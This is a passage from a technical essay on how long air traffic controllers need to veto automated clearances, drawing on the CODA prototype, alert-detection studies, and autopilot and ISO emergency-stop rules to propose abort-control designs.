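In the typical case, a controller has about half a minute to veto the machine's solution and still fix the conflict, so a 30-second veto window would just about fit. In the slow case, the controller has 5 seconds, hardly enough to read the announcement. The same window would then let the controller cancel the machine's solution up to 25 seconds after it had become too late to replace it with this turn.

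Designers would be unwise to plan around the typical pilot, because delays vary widely. The most common delay in the Swedish data was about 11 seconds, but some exceeded a minute, and crews were slowest above flight level 300, where this example takes place. Wüstenbecker and colleagues also trained a model to predict when an aircraft would begin to respond. It explained 24% of the variation in delay for heading changes and 1% for level changes. Software can forecast a turn well once it has started, but it can't reliably predict whether a crew will take 10 seconds or 50 to start it.

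A long veto window also delays the machine's correct clearances. If the software sends its turn by data link and the exchange takes 49 seconds, as in the early Maastricht trials, the message has to leave within 19 seconds of the announcement, so a 30-second window would make even a correct turn arrive too late. This is a strong reason not to use data link, or any software that depends on it, for conflicts that are already close.

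In some ways the example understates the time a controller would have. Jets meeting head-on close faster than jets on crossing routes, and a 60-degree turn could begin about 22 seconds later than a 30-degree one. If a lower level were free, a descent at the Swedish average rate would create 1,000 feet of vertical separation in 23 seconds, which could give the controller most of another minute. In other ways the example overstates the time, since no controller aims to keep jets exactly 5 miles apart.

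The easiest remedy is for the software to announce its action earlier. Each extra 10 seconds of window requires only 2.5 more miles of separation. In the slow case, a 15-second window would fit if the software announced when the jets were 43 miles apart, and a 30-second window would fit at a little over 46. Five minutes before the breach, the jets are still 80 miles apart, and even a one-minute window would do no harm. But predictions are less certain further ahead, so the software would more often propose to solve conflicts that would have gone away by themselves, and each of those proposals takes some of the controller's attention.

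### CODA, a design with a veto window

One European project has presented controllers with a veto window and asked what they thought of it. CODA, the Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant, is a prototype for controllers in upper airspace. *Human Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) covers its trials with controllers and classes it as exploratory research, at the second-lowest of nine levels of technical maturity. The design comes from *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026).

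CODA has three modes. In Manual, the assistant watches and informs the controller, who does the work. In Proactive-Light, it offers to take over a task and waits for the controller to agree (approval mode). In Proactive-Strong, it starts taking over the task, notifies the controller and leaves a short time to object (veto mode).

The software moves between the modes by itself, using three measures: how complex the traffic is, how many routine tasks are waiting, and how strained the controller seems to be. The last comes from sensors that may track brain activity, heart rate or eye movements. Each measure is low, medium or high, counted as 1, 2 or 3, once for the present and once for the near future. The software combines the two values:

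score = (weight of the present × present value) + (weight of the forecast × forecast value)

The two weights add up to 1. If they are equal, traffic that is medium now and about to become high scores 2.5. The software takes the highest of the three scores and compares it with a threshold for each mode. It steps up a mode when the score has stayed at or above the threshold for a set time, and steps down when the score has stayed at or below a second, lower threshold, usually for at least as long. The gap between the thresholds and the waiting times keep the software from switching rapidly back and forth between modes. Veyrié and colleagues leave the values to be set for each installation.

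The software may enter Proactive-Strong mode only if it has a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state, and it must leave that mode if the estimate becomes unreliable. Without a reliable estimate, it can go no higher than approval mode.

The three measures each have a present and a forecast value, and these values can combine in 729 ways, too many to review one by one. The team therefore also built a small decision tree that groups the combinations into a few readable rules. To see whether people agreed with the switching, they collected 215 judgements from project partners, students and expert controllers on whether automation should increase, decrease or stay the same in a given situation.

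The software moves to veto mode when traffic, tasks or strain are high, because a busy controller is the one who needs help. The controller then has to catch mistakes within a few seconds, just when they are likely to be slowest. The terms in the time condition therefore grow as the window opens, and a window tested in light traffic may be too short in the traffic that triggers it.

CODA can live with this because of what it isn't allowed to do. Its designers bar it from keeping aircraft apart. It may support a task only if the task:

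- doesn't create, change or replace a clearance that concerns separation or is otherwise safety-critical;
- has no direct and immediate effect on the separation minimum;
- has limited duration and consequences;
- stays visible to the controller, who can interrupt it, reverse it and recover from it;
- isn't ambiguous given the traffic and conversations of the moment.

Changing an aircraft's transponder code (the four digits that identify it to radar) normally passes the test. A speed change may pass if its purpose is to smooth the flow of traffic, but it fails if its purpose is to keep two aircraft apart. The assistant may not take over any task for a flight in a detected or suspected conflict. When CODA "assumes" a task, the prototype only lists that task as the assistant's, which doesn't authorize the software to issue separation clearances.

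### Five seconds, ten or fifteen

The team developed the design through three workshops at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. Eight expert controllers took part, all ENAC instructors with more than 15 years' experience. At the first workshop, in November 2023, four of them and three student controllers discussed which tasks an assistant might take on and which it should never handle. At the second, in July 2024, two of them and two engineering students reviewed early screens. The group wanted an explicit way to cancel what the assistant had started, and the team gave the prototype a 5-second window for cancelling.

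The third workshop, in October 2024, had two expert controllers and no students. They rejected the 5 seconds as "much too short" and said 10 would be better and "15 even better". Perhaps more importantly, they suggested that the controller should still be able to take back a task the assistant hasn't started.

Veyrié and colleagues turned this into two requirements. The window should be longer or adjustable, and the controller should be able to reclaim a task until a defined commit point, the start of execution. Reclaiming a task before that point cancels the action. After it, the controller still takes back responsibility for the task but has to use normal procedures to correct anything already done.

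The reclaim rule is well designed because it lets the controller stop an action even after the countdown ends, as long as the assistant hasn't yet acted. If the countdown lasts 10 seconds and the assistant won't act for another minute, the controller has 70 seconds. The length of the countdown therefore matters only when the assistant has to act as soon as it ends.

The figures of 10 or 15 seconds are a very weak basis for a specification. Two people gave them in a two-hour discussion of a prototype, and nobody measured how long a controller takes to notice and veto an action. The figures also apply to routine tasks, and deciding whether a descent is safe takes more thought than deciding who should change a transponder code.

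The rejection of 5 seconds is more convincing than the preference for 15. Two experienced instructors reviewing a screen in a quiet room thought 5 seconds was too short, and a controller with a full sector is unlikely to need less time than they did. In the FAA's old simulations, many controllers took more than 15 seconds to respond to an alert, and 95% of responses came within about 30 seconds. If a veto takes as long, even a 15-second window would close while many controllers were still deciding. In the slow version of the head-on example, the longest window that fitted was 5 seconds, so veto mode doesn't suit a conflict that close.

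The same two controllers wanted far more warning of a change of mode. They asked for 5 or 6 minutes and found 3 minutes uncomfortable, because the change affects how they plan the traffic. Thinking about vetoes only in seconds overlooks the value of this earlier warning. A controller who has known for five minutes that the software intends to handle a flight has done most of the noticing and understanding before any countdown begins.

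### When the window closes in silence

When the countdown ends and the controller has done nothing, the controller may have checked the action and agreed with it, may still be thinking, or may never have seen it. In veto mode, the software can't distinguish these cases and treats them all as consent.

Automation can act without prior approval when the job is small and reversible. The Maastricht centre has used data link to send transponder code changes automatically once a flight met certain conditions, and controllers could override the system at any time. FlightGlobal reported that up to 400 aircraft a day needed the instruction and that automation would save about 40 minutes of controllers' work. That is about 6 seconds per aircraft. Asking for approval each time would take up much of the time saved, and a wrong code is a nuisance that a controller can correct.

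A clearance that keeps aircraft apart is different, at least while there is time to do something else. With five minutes to go, little is lost if the software treats silence as "not yet", keeps the proposal open and draws more attention to it. This is approval mode with a reminder, and it protects against cases like the unentered climb.

When little time is left, waiting for a controller's approval becomes the dangerous choice. If the jets are 25 miles apart and nobody has acted, a system that must wait for approval will still be waiting when they lose separation. *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts* (2008) describes a design in which controllers can hand a conflict to the system, and the system may send its own solution without approval once the time to loss of separation falls below a set value. The system would use a different data link service from the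 one that carries routine clearances, and it would need to, because routine exchanges can take too long.

To the software, a controller who is solving the conflict by voice can look exactly like one who hasn't noticed it. If the controller has just turned the first jet right and the software then turns the second one left, towards the same side, each turn will cancel out much of the other's effect. So the software should look for signs that somebody is already acting, such as the controller transmitting or a crew selecting a new level or heading. It could also pause the countdown while the microphone is open, but on a busy frequency the microphone is open much of the time, so the pause would have to end before the last useful moment to send anything.

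A "seen it" button would remove some of the ambiguity, because pressing it would show that the controller had looked at the announcement but had not yet decided. But pressing it takes almost as much effort as pressing "accept", so for separation clearances a centre might as well ask for approval.

The most defensible arrangement is probably to let the task and the time left determine what the system does when a controller doesn't answer a proposal. It would proceed with routine tasks, wait for an answer on separation clearances, and act alone on those only when the time left falls below a fixed threshold. The drawback is that controllers must know at every moment which rule applies. A controller who thinks a clearance is still waiting for an answer, when the system has just issued it, may send a second aircraft into the path of the first. Below the threshold, the safety case must hold even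 if the controller does nothing.

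## Showing the controller what the machine is about to do

The veto window runs whether or not the controller is looking at the announcement. If the announcement is a line of grey text in a corner of the screen, most of a thirty-second window can pass before anyone reads it.

To stop a descent to flight level 320 in time, a controller must be able to tell which aircraft it concerns, what will change, why, when the system will send the message, what happens if nobody acts, and how to stop it. Brighter text solves only part of this problem. A flashing box with no time on it, for example, leaves the controller guessing whether there is time to finish a radio call first.

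### Five questions and a mark of origin

Veyrié and colleagues built the cues in CODA, the prototype assistant for routine tasks, around five questions from their workshops with controllers. The table applies those questions to the descent, although CODA may not handle separation.

| The controller's question | What CODA shows | What a display could show for the descent |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | A new proposal, or a task that has passed to the assistant | New level 320, currently 340 |
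| Which flight or task is affected? | The callsign, the task and who owns it | A marker on the second airliner's label |
| Why now? | A short reason, with more on request | Crossing traffic at 340, predicted to pass at 3 miles |
| What happens next? | The result if the controller does nothing, with a countdown | Message goes out in 25 seconds |
| What can I do? | The available controls, such as approve, veto or take back | Cancel |

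In veto mode, the fourth answer matters most, because doing nothing counts as consent. For a separation clearance, that answer should probably also cover what happens if the controller cancels, including how long they would then have to solve the conflict by hand.

At the last workshop, the controllers also asked for "a CODA symbol" on the radar display next to any value the assistant had changed. If the assistant changed the level in an aircraft's label from 340 to 320, the symbol would show that the new value came from software. Without it, a controller coming back from a phone call might think a colleague had entered the level and trust it as a colleague's entry. Veyrié and colleagues warn that controllers can misjudge the origin, authority and reliability of information when the assistant's entries look like everything else on the screen.

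If the display shows where a change came from only after the change is complete, the controller sees this too late to veto it. The display therefore needs to show a pending level differently from one already sent. Otherwise, the controller may believe that the crew has the clearance when there is still time to cancel it.

### How much controllers miss

Controllers can overlook even an urgent signal. *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware* (Li, Li and Lyu, 2025) cites the runway collision at Tokyo's Haneda airport, where controllers missed a blinking warning. Three experiments indicate roughly how often controllers miss such signals.

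In *Red Alert*, Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais (2020) had 22 experienced controllers merge several streams of arrivals towards a runway in a demanding simulation. Six times in each 15-minute session, a conflict alert blinked in red on an aircraft's label, and the controllers had to click on that aircraft. In one of the two sessions, the whole screen also flashed orange-red for 0.3 seconds with each alert.

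Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues (*Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications*, 2014) tested five alert designs on 30 specialists, five of them controllers, at the French civil aviation research centre. The participants guided one aircraft along a route while alerts appeared on other aircraft at least 18 centimetres away on the screen. Li and colleagues had 26 postgraduate students monitor simulated traffic for 50 minutes while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The students had to record 189 warnings, each visible for 10 seconds.

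| Signal | Who had to notice it | Missed | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinking red text, heavy traffic (Saint-Lot and colleagues) | 22 controllers | 42% | 9.7 seconds |
| The same text plus a full-screen flash | The same controllers | 31% | 6.4 seconds |
| Static coloured text (Imbert and colleagues) | 30 specialists | 8% | About 3 seconds longer than the moving designs |
| Blinking coloured text | The same specialists | 9% | About 3 seconds longer than the moving designs |
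| Three designs that used movement | The same specialists | None | Under 3 seconds |
| Text warnings in a fixed area (Li and colleagues) | 26 students | 9%, with another 2% misread | Limited to 10 seconds |

Blinking text did far worse in the first experiment than in the second, most likely because of the workload. Saint-Lot and colleagues designed their traffic to absorb the controllers' attention, while Imbert and colleagues told participants to prioritize the alerts. The worse result is the safer guide for a system like CODA, which enters veto mode when the controller is busy. Controllers who noticed the alert took an average of 9.7 seconds to click on it, so they would typically have missed CODA's original 5-second veto window.

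A controller can't veto an action without noticing its announcement, so the share of announcements that controllers notice sets an upper limit on the share of dangerous clearances they catch. In the earlier example of five dangerous clearances a day, if controllers notice 58% of announcements, at least two of the five go out on an average day, however good their judgement.

People can also look at a warning without taking it in. Of the 532 failures that Li and colleagues counted, 328 were warnings the students never looked at. The students looked at another 109 without recording them, and misread the other 95. They were more likely to look without responding when one warning immediately followed another. The participants were students doing a simplified task, so the rates may not carry over to controllers. Still, a designer who uses an eye tracker to confirm that the controller has seen an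 announcement should expect it to be wrong some of the time.

### At the aircraft's label or in a separate panel

The controller has to judge the proposed descent against the traffic around the aircraft. A cue at the aircraft's label is next to that traffic. If the cue is on a separate panel, the controller has to read a callsign, find the aircraft on the radar display, judge the proposal there and return to the panel to answer it.

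In *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working*, a study at the German Aerospace Center, Böhm, Meier and colleagues designed two panels for working with a "digital controller", software that issues clearances to some of the aircraft in a sector. One panel listed flights as strips of text. The other repeated the radar picture on a second display and added the software's plans. Four controllers and six other experts dealt with a request in the panel, then looked back at the main display and tried to spot what had changed in the meantime.

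Participants found 67% of the changes with the strips and 63% with the copied radar picture, and took nearly 14 seconds in both cases. With either panel, they found most changes in the conflict scenario but only about half in the scenario where an aircraft received a more direct route. They looked back and forth an average of 1.2 times with the copied picture and 2.9 times with the strips, and rated the copied picture higher. But they would have preferred everything in the main display, which Böhm and colleagues did not test. With ten people and still images, small differences between the two panels mean little. The more useful result is that people who had just looked away to a panel missed about a third of the changes.

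*Supporting dynamic change detection* (2016) tested a table that listed recent changes to help participants notice them in a simulated air traffic task. The table made participants worse at detecting changes, perhaps because using it took attention they needed for the traffic.

Putting everything at the label causes other problems. Labels are small and already crowded, and they overlap in dense traffic. They can also be far from where the controller is looking. Imbert and colleagues calculate that on a typical 66-centimetre screen, the zone of comfortable colour vision extends only about 19 centimetres from the point of gaze. They add that controllers in some French centres can shift the radar picture to follow traffic into the next sector, which may leave part of their own sector off the screen, along with any cues on aircraft there.

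Controllers may also confuse an experimental assistant's suggestions with the output of certified tools. They rely on the radar display because every item on it has passed strict checks, so a suggestion shown beside a conflict alert may look equally trustworthy. Veyrié and colleagues recommend showing the essentials near the aircraft, marked with their source, and keeping detailed reasons and logs in an adjacent layer that the controller can open. They gave the CODA prototype a separate interface because of the project's technical set-up, and don't recommend that for operational use.

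The split they recommend seems right for a veto. Everything the controller needs to cancel an action should appear beside the aircraft on the map, and a panel can list all pending actions in order, including those for aircraft outside the visible area.

### Colour, movement and sound

Colour is the least disruptive cue and the easiest to miss. Imbert and colleagues tested two text designs already used in French centres, a static one for warnings and a blinking one for urgent alerts. Participants did not respond significantly faster to the blinking text than to the static text.

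Movement worked much better, but two of the moving designs made participants worse at their main task. One darkened the rest of the radar picture and made the alerted aircraft vibrate. The other drew circles that closed in on the alerted aircraft from the one the participant was guiding. The best compromise was a set of four yellow chevrons that pulsed outwards from the aircraft's label, which did not make participants worse at the main task. Nobody missed any of these three alerts.

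In the *Red Alert* experiment, Saint-Lot and colleagues had not told the controllers about the screen flash, and half of them took it for a technical fault or a deliberate distraction. With the flash, controllers who understood it caught 91.7% of the alerts, while the others caught 47%. Noticing more alerts may also have helped controllers work out what the flash meant, which could explain part of the difference. Controllers would still need training before anyone relied on such a signal. The flash also doesn't show them where to look.

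Sound reaches a controller who is looking elsewhere, but controllers already spend much of their time listening to the radio. Böhm and colleagues dropped a design that communicated mainly by audio after the experts found that it disturbed concentration, though participants found a short signal tone useful. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) recommends spreading signals across the senses so that one doesn't mask another, and giving important signals features that no other signal shares.

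This second recommendation limits what a machine's announcement may look like. If blinking red text means that two aircraft are about to lose separation, a routine proposal can't also use it. CODA's designers avoided visual patterns that resemble separation tools. A system should use the most effective signals least, so it could start with a subtle outline around the label and add movement only if the controller hasn't responded as the commit point approaches.

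### When almost every announcement is harmless

In the invented example of 5,000 clearances a day, five of them dangerous, a controller who checks every announcement will find nothing to veto in about 999 of every 1,000. Existing alerts give some idea of how this affects people.

In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) examined 607 conflict alerts from live operations in the United States. Controllers in en-route centres did not respond to 62% of them, and none of those unanswered alerts led to an operational error. When controllers did act, they usually did so before the alert appeared. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81–87% of the conflict alerts were unnecessary and fear that so many will dull controllers' response to real ones.

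In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar data on 497 alerts. They found that 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower or less likely to respond to true ones. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports a much higher rate of false alerts in West African upper airspace, where experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts to be false. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 73% reported more workload and 38% said they were less aware of the traffic situation.

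The finding from Wickens and colleagues is reassuring for conflict alerts, but it may not hold for veto announcements. Controllers often responded before the alert because they could see the conflict developing in the traffic. They can't see in the traffic that software is about to send a descent instruction, so if they start to ignore announcements, they may have no other warning.

Software may also make more needless proposals when controllers have the least time to check them. In CANSO's *Searching for human-machine teaming best practices*, Markus Klopf of Frequentis, a company that supplies control centres, notes that extreme weather can keep controllers from updating the system promptly, which causes false alarms. Software that proposes clearances from the same outdated information would make more bad proposals too.

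One remedy is to make the announcements stronger as the situation becomes more urgent, as Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend for alerts. They also suggest that an alert a controller has suppressed should return by itself if the situation gets worse. For veto announcements, urgency should depend on more than the time left to veto. A clearance that will bring an aircraft near other traffic should have a stronger signal than one into empty sky, even if both are due to go out in 20 seconds.

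### Countdown, path and mode

A countdown lets the controller decide whether to finish a radio call before dealing with the proposal. It has to account for the system's own delay so that it ends at the real commit point. When several countdowns run at once, the controller looks at the one closest to zero, even though another action may be more dangerous. CODA's screen instead places upcoming tasks along a vertical timeline, with blue lines marking when to review or execute them. The timeline shows the order of several actions at a glance, but takes up more room than a number at the label.

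A preview of the resulting path helps the controller see what will change. For a turn, the software can draw the new route on the map. A descent is harder to show, because a radar map is flat and the aircraft follows the same line at flight level 320 as at 340. The display would need to add a side view or highlight the other aircraft that the descent passes close to. Drawing the paths of all pending clearances at once would hide the traffic under lines, so a preview should probably appear only for the aircraft the controller selects.

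The bigger danger is that a preview can make a bad clearance look safe. In the earlier example, where nobody had entered the third aircraft's climb to 320, the preview would use the same incomplete data as the proposal, so the descent would seem to lead into empty space. Showing the level the software expects for each nearby aircraft would help, because a controller who sees the third aircraft marked as staying at 300 might spot the mistake.

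A permanent sign of the current mode lets the controller see whether an action will stop or go ahead if they do not respond. CODA always displays its mode and signals every change, and the workshop controllers wanted the mode colour-coded on the time bar. Such a sign takes little space, but people may stop noticing it because it is always there. One sign for the whole sector would also mislead if the rule differed between aircraft. CODA's assistant takes over particular tasks or flights, and the screen lists each flight in either the controller's column or the assistant's. The equivalent on a radar display would be a small mark in each aircraft's label showing whether the controller or the assistant has the flight.

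### How much to explain

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Interface design for human-automation collaboration in highly automated ATC environments*, Vaiopoulos (2023) tested a display meant to make an automated controller's behaviour understandable. It added visual explanations and interactive elements to an ordinary radar display. Fifteen active controllers from the Maastricht centre tried a prototype with static traffic scenarios and rated their experience.

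The explanations enabled the controllers to understand what the automation planned and why. Their ratings correlated significantly with their general attitudes to new technology, so a favourable rating may partly reflect those attitudes. Vaiopoulos concludes that parts of the design need simplifying and that tests in moving traffic should follow. The lack of such tests is the main gap for an abort, because static scenarios can't show whether a controller would understand the explanation before the clearance went out.

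Controllers have little time even without an explanation to read. *Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory* (Cardosi, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, 1992) describes one of the FAA's 1992 simulator tests, in which the tool listed its proposals in a terse text code, such as a callsign followed by "R30" for a 30-degree right turn, and gave no reasons. The eight controllers took an average of 17.7 seconds to notice a proposal, understand it and declare it acceptable, with individual times ranging from 3 to 71 seconds. These times cover only accepted proposals, and finding a reason to reject one may take more or less time.

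In the typical version of the head-on example, the last useful moment to abort came 31 seconds after the announcement. A controller who needed 17.7 seconds to judge the proposal would have 13 seconds left. Reading a twenty-word explanation takes about 5 seconds, more than a third of that time. In the slow version of the example, the controller would have no time left after judging the proposal.

Explanations might save controllers more time than they take. The controllers in the 1992 study had to check for themselves whether each turn led into a thunderstorm or restricted airspace. A display that marked both along the proposed path could have shortened that check. The controllers also found the tool unreliable and said they would be reluctant to use it in real operations, and better explanations might have shown them when to trust it. But a convincing explanation can also make a controller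 too willing to accept a bad proposal.

The controllers who reviewed CODA wanted to see what the assistant was doing, but they did not ask for longer or more frequent explanations. One comment was "You don't want to lose time by checking". Veyrié and colleagues responded with a short cue that appears automatically and a fuller reason that the controller can open. They haven't shown that this improves understanding or speed.

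Giving the explanation earlier resolves much of the dispute. Five minutes before a conflict, a controller has time to open the details, compare alternatives and ask why the software recommends a descent rather than a turn. Once the countdown is running, the controller mainly needs to see the software's assumptions about nearby traffic, because a controller can recognise a wrong assumption in a second or two.

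## The abort control itself

Once a controller has recognised a wrong assumption, they spend the remaining seconds operating the abort control. Cockpits and factories have had stop controls for decades, and the rules for them are detailed enough to borrow from when designing this one.

The US rule for autopilots in large aircraft is *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* (eCFR), and the FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014) describes one acceptable way to meet it. Europe's standard has a section with the same number, and the FAA (1997) asked an advisory committee to help align the two. The emergency-stop standard for machinery is ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2015), which has been under periodic review since October 2025.

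These models assume that somebody can safely switch the machine off. A power press is harmless once it stops, and a pilot who disconnects the autopilot can fly the aircraft by hand. But aircraft can't stop in mid-air when air traffic control software is switched off. ISO excludes machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and the software controlling a busy sector might well be one. A controller can usually stop a message safely before the software sends it, and most of the requirements borrowed from these models fit that narrower task.

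### Reach

The autopilot rule requires a quick-disengagement control on both control wheels. The FAA's guidance is that a pilot should be able to find the control without looking and press it with one hand, without shifting grip, while the other hand stays on the thrust levers. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), the first edition of the emergency-stop standard, calls for a stop device at every operator station. Both editions define an emergency stop as one that a person starts with a single action.

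A controller's hands move between the mouse, the keyboard and the radio switch, with no control wheel on which to mount an abort button. A cancel button beside the aircraft's label is close to the traffic the controller is judging, but it moves with the aircraft, so the controller has to aim at it. A physical key stays in place and the controller can find it by touch, but pressing it doesn't identify which aircraft the controller means.

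The keystroke-level model, a set of average times that Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell published in 1980, can be used to estimate roughly how long each choice takes. In the model, moving a hand to another device takes 0.4 seconds, pressing a key or button 0.2, pointing with a mouse 1.1 and preparing mentally for a step 1.35. Reaching for a fixed key and pressing it therefore takes 0.6 seconds, and pointing at the label and clicking takes 1.3. If the cancel command is in a menu, the controller has to open the menu, pick out the right line and click it, which takes almost 4 seconds. In the slow version of the head-on example, the controller had 5 seconds for everything. The model's times are for practised, error-free office work, so a controller under pressure would probably be slower.

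A fixed key can cancel whichever announcement is highlighted on the screen, but only the controller should be able to move the highlight. If the software moves it to a more urgent announcement just as the controller presses the key, the key cancels the wrong one.

If the controller presses the key with nothing selected, it could hold every unsent message in the sector for ten seconds while the controller finds the right one. This would be useful when conflicts are minutes away but dangerous when aircraft are already close. Two jets closing at 900 knots lose 2.5 nautical miles of separation in ten seconds, and one of the held messages may be the instruction to turn that keeps them apart.

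If a tactical and a planning controller share the sector, each needs the abort control, just as each pilot does. When people have pressed more than one stop device, ISO's 1996 edition requires them to reset every one before the machine can restart. Likewise, one controller's "accept" should not undo the other's "cancel".

### How much one press should stop

A controller may distrust one clearance or the whole system, and a single button can't serve both cases well.

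| Scope | What the press stops | When it fits | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | The descent to flight level 320 | This proposal is wrong | All the software's other work |
| One flight | Every machine clearance to that airliner | The controller knows something about the flight that the software doesn't | Work on other flights |
| One function | Every level change the software selects | Bad data affects one kind of clearance | Turns, speed changes and routine tasks |
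| Whole sector | Every clearance the software would send | The software is erratic, or nobody can tell what is wrong | Tracking, conflict alerts and the controller's own messages |

Under ISO's rules, an emergency stop covers the whole machine by default, but a designer may narrow it when, for example, stopping all the linked machinery could create new hazards. In air traffic control that risk is normal, so the stop with the smallest scope should be the easiest to reach. The helicopter version of the autopilot rule, eCFR's *§ 29.1329 Automatic pilot and flight guidance system*, already allows for partial stops by letting a pilot disengage the system or just a malfunctioning component.

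ISO also requires that people can identify what each stop device covers. A controller who has cancelled one descent may believe that the software will stop sending instructions to that flight. If it then sends a speed change, the controller was wrong about who is handling the aircraft. The buttons for "this clearance" and "this flight" need to look different, and each button's label should show what pressing it does.

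Under ISO's standard, an emergency stop overrides every other function but must not impair other protections, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. Similarly, a full stop in an air traffic sector should prevent the software from choosing and sending clearances but leave the conflict alerts running. A design that shut down the shared traffic data along with the software would fail this requirement.

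Nobody should have to weigh the effects before pressing the abort control, but this requirement is harder to transfer to air traffic control. A controller can come close to meeting it when stopping one unsent proposal with minutes to spare, but it is impossible to meet for a whole sector because somebody has to take over the traffic.

It also fails when two clearances belong together. Suppose the software resolves a head-on conflict by turning one jet right and, ten seconds later, sending the other a matching turn. A stop between the two messages would leave only the first jet with an instruction to turn. ISO distinguishes two kinds of stop for machines. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, while a category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A sector-wide stop could similarly either block everything immediately or first complete the pairs of clearances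 the software had begun. The controller would have to know which kind of stop the button triggers, and the display should present linked clearances as one item from the start.

### A stop that people will use

A large stop may also go unused. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that people avoid an emergency stop because it can mean a costly interruption and a slow restart. Instead, they let the process run or find a way around it.

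Herrmann's example is the emergency brake assistant in trucks. When a car joins the motorway close in front, the assistant may brake even if the driver doesn't want it to. Some drivers switch it off at such places and forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that interrupts the assistant for a preset time, after which it resumes and signals that it has done so. He calls this an intervention. It is limited in time or to a single case, the system stays active in the background, and either the person or the system can end it without a restart.

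The whole-sector stop is the controller's emergency stop. The strongest reason for also offering the smaller scopes is that, without them, a controller with doubts about one descent would have to choose between disrupting the whole sector and letting the descent continue, and would probably let it continue.

Herrmann also orders interventions by the mental effort they take. Rejecting a decision or pausing the process takes the least, changing the decision or taking over by hand takes more, and temporarily changing the data or rules behind the decision takes still more. In the example of the climb that nobody entered, the controller could cancel the descent to 320, change it to another level, or record in the software that 320 is occupied. Correcting the data takes longest, but it prevents the next wrong proposal. A sensible design would let the controller cancel first and correct the data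 afterwards.

Automatic resumption is much harder to accept at a controller's desk than in a truck, because a timer might return a flight to the software while the controller is busy with it. Under ISO's approach, a stop instead holds until somebody deliberately resets it. But a controller may forget to do so and go on handling a flight by hand for an hour after the reason has passed. The timer could address both problems by restoring the software's proposals but not its power to act on them. After ten minutes, for example, the software could display a prompt to resume, and it would work in approval mode for that flight until the controller agreed.

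Herrmann argues from reasoning and everyday examples. He acknowledges that no empirical studies have yet derived requirements for such an interface, and that laboratory tests are difficult because the problems that prompt interventions are rare and hard to reproduce. He warns that many employees will dare to reject a machine's result only if their organisation backs them. An abort control that is easy to use and reverse won't help much in a centre where every veto leads to an awkward conversation with a supervisor.

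People may also hesitate because they don't know what to do next. A pilot going around has a practised manoeuvre to follow, and on many airliners pressing a single switch on or near the thrust levers changes the flight guidance to a climb. The nearest equivalent for a controller would be a second solution that the software keeps ready, but if it came from the same wrong data as the first, it might well contain the same mistake.

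Under FAA guidance, disconnecting the automatic thrust should not interfere with timely thrust changes for a go-around. Cancelling a machine's clearance should likewise leave the controller free to issue another at once, with no dialogue box to close and no locked label.

### Guards, confirmations and undo

Designers have to prevent accidental stops without slowing deliberate ones. The FAA advises that an autopilot should not disengage when a pilot gently bumps the control column while getting into a seat, but should disengage when a pilot clearly means to overpower it. On some aircraft types, the threshold outside the approach is 25 pounds of force. Under ISO's 1996 edition, measures against accidental use should not make the device harder to reach.

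A confirmation box is the worst choice for a single clearance. By the keystroke-level times, reading it, pointing and clicking add about 2.7 seconds, more than half of the 5 seconds in the slow example. It also protects less than it seems to, because people who see the same question every day learn to click through it. A hinged cover over a physical key adds perhaps 0.6 seconds, if lifting it takes about as long as one more hand movement and press. A button that the controller must hold down for a second adds one second.

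Undo is the best protection for a single action because it doesn't slow the abort. If a controller cancels the wrong proposal, the conflict returns to "unsolved" and the controller can normally restore the proposal. But the software mustn't just resend the old message. An airliner at 450 knots moves 2.5 miles in 20 seconds, so the software has to check the clearance again and open a new veto window. Undo should disappear from the screen once the cancelled clearance is useless.

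A sector-wide stop pressed by accident is far more disruptive, so a cover seems worth the 0.6-second delay. The "accept" button also deserves protection, because pressing it by mistake sends a clearance to an aircraft. The FAA notes in its guidance that pilots have confused the speed and heading knobs on the autopilot panel. Designers should not put identical "accept" and "cancel" boxes side by side.

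### Proof that the abort took effect

When an autopilot disengages, the rule requires a warning that each pilot can see and hear and can't mistake for any other warning in the cockpit, even when a pilot has just pressed the button to disengage it. The FAA wants the sound to last long enough for the crew to recognise it, but not so long that it interferes with their conversation. Pilots can silence it by pressing the disengagement control a second time.

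A sound for every cancelled clearance would be too much in a control room. A visible change at the label is enough for a successful abort, and the sound can be kept for aborts that fail. Herrmann requires that everyone affected can tell when an intervention begins and ends, which in a control centre includes the planning controller and sometimes the next sector.

The autopilot rule is also strict about what counts as evidence. The position of a selector switch isn't an acceptable indication of the current mode, since a switch can point to a mode that the system hasn't entered. For the same reason, a cancel button that turns grey proves only that the screen registered the click. The confirmation has to come from the component that sends the messages, and it can take three forms:

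- *cancelled*: the message never left;
- *too late*: the message had already passed the commit point;
- *unconfirmed*: no reply came back, so the controller should assume that the message went out.

The "unconfirmed" state needs a short time limit, probably about a second. Without one, the controller will be watching a spinning symbol while the crew reads the clearance.

### Whose command counts

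The abort must override the software it stops. The relevant principle in Jalaeian and colleagues' design guidelines is to "defer to people". ISO more precisely requires that the stop override all other functions in every operating mode, that no start command work until somebody resets the stop by hand, and that the reset itself not start the machine.

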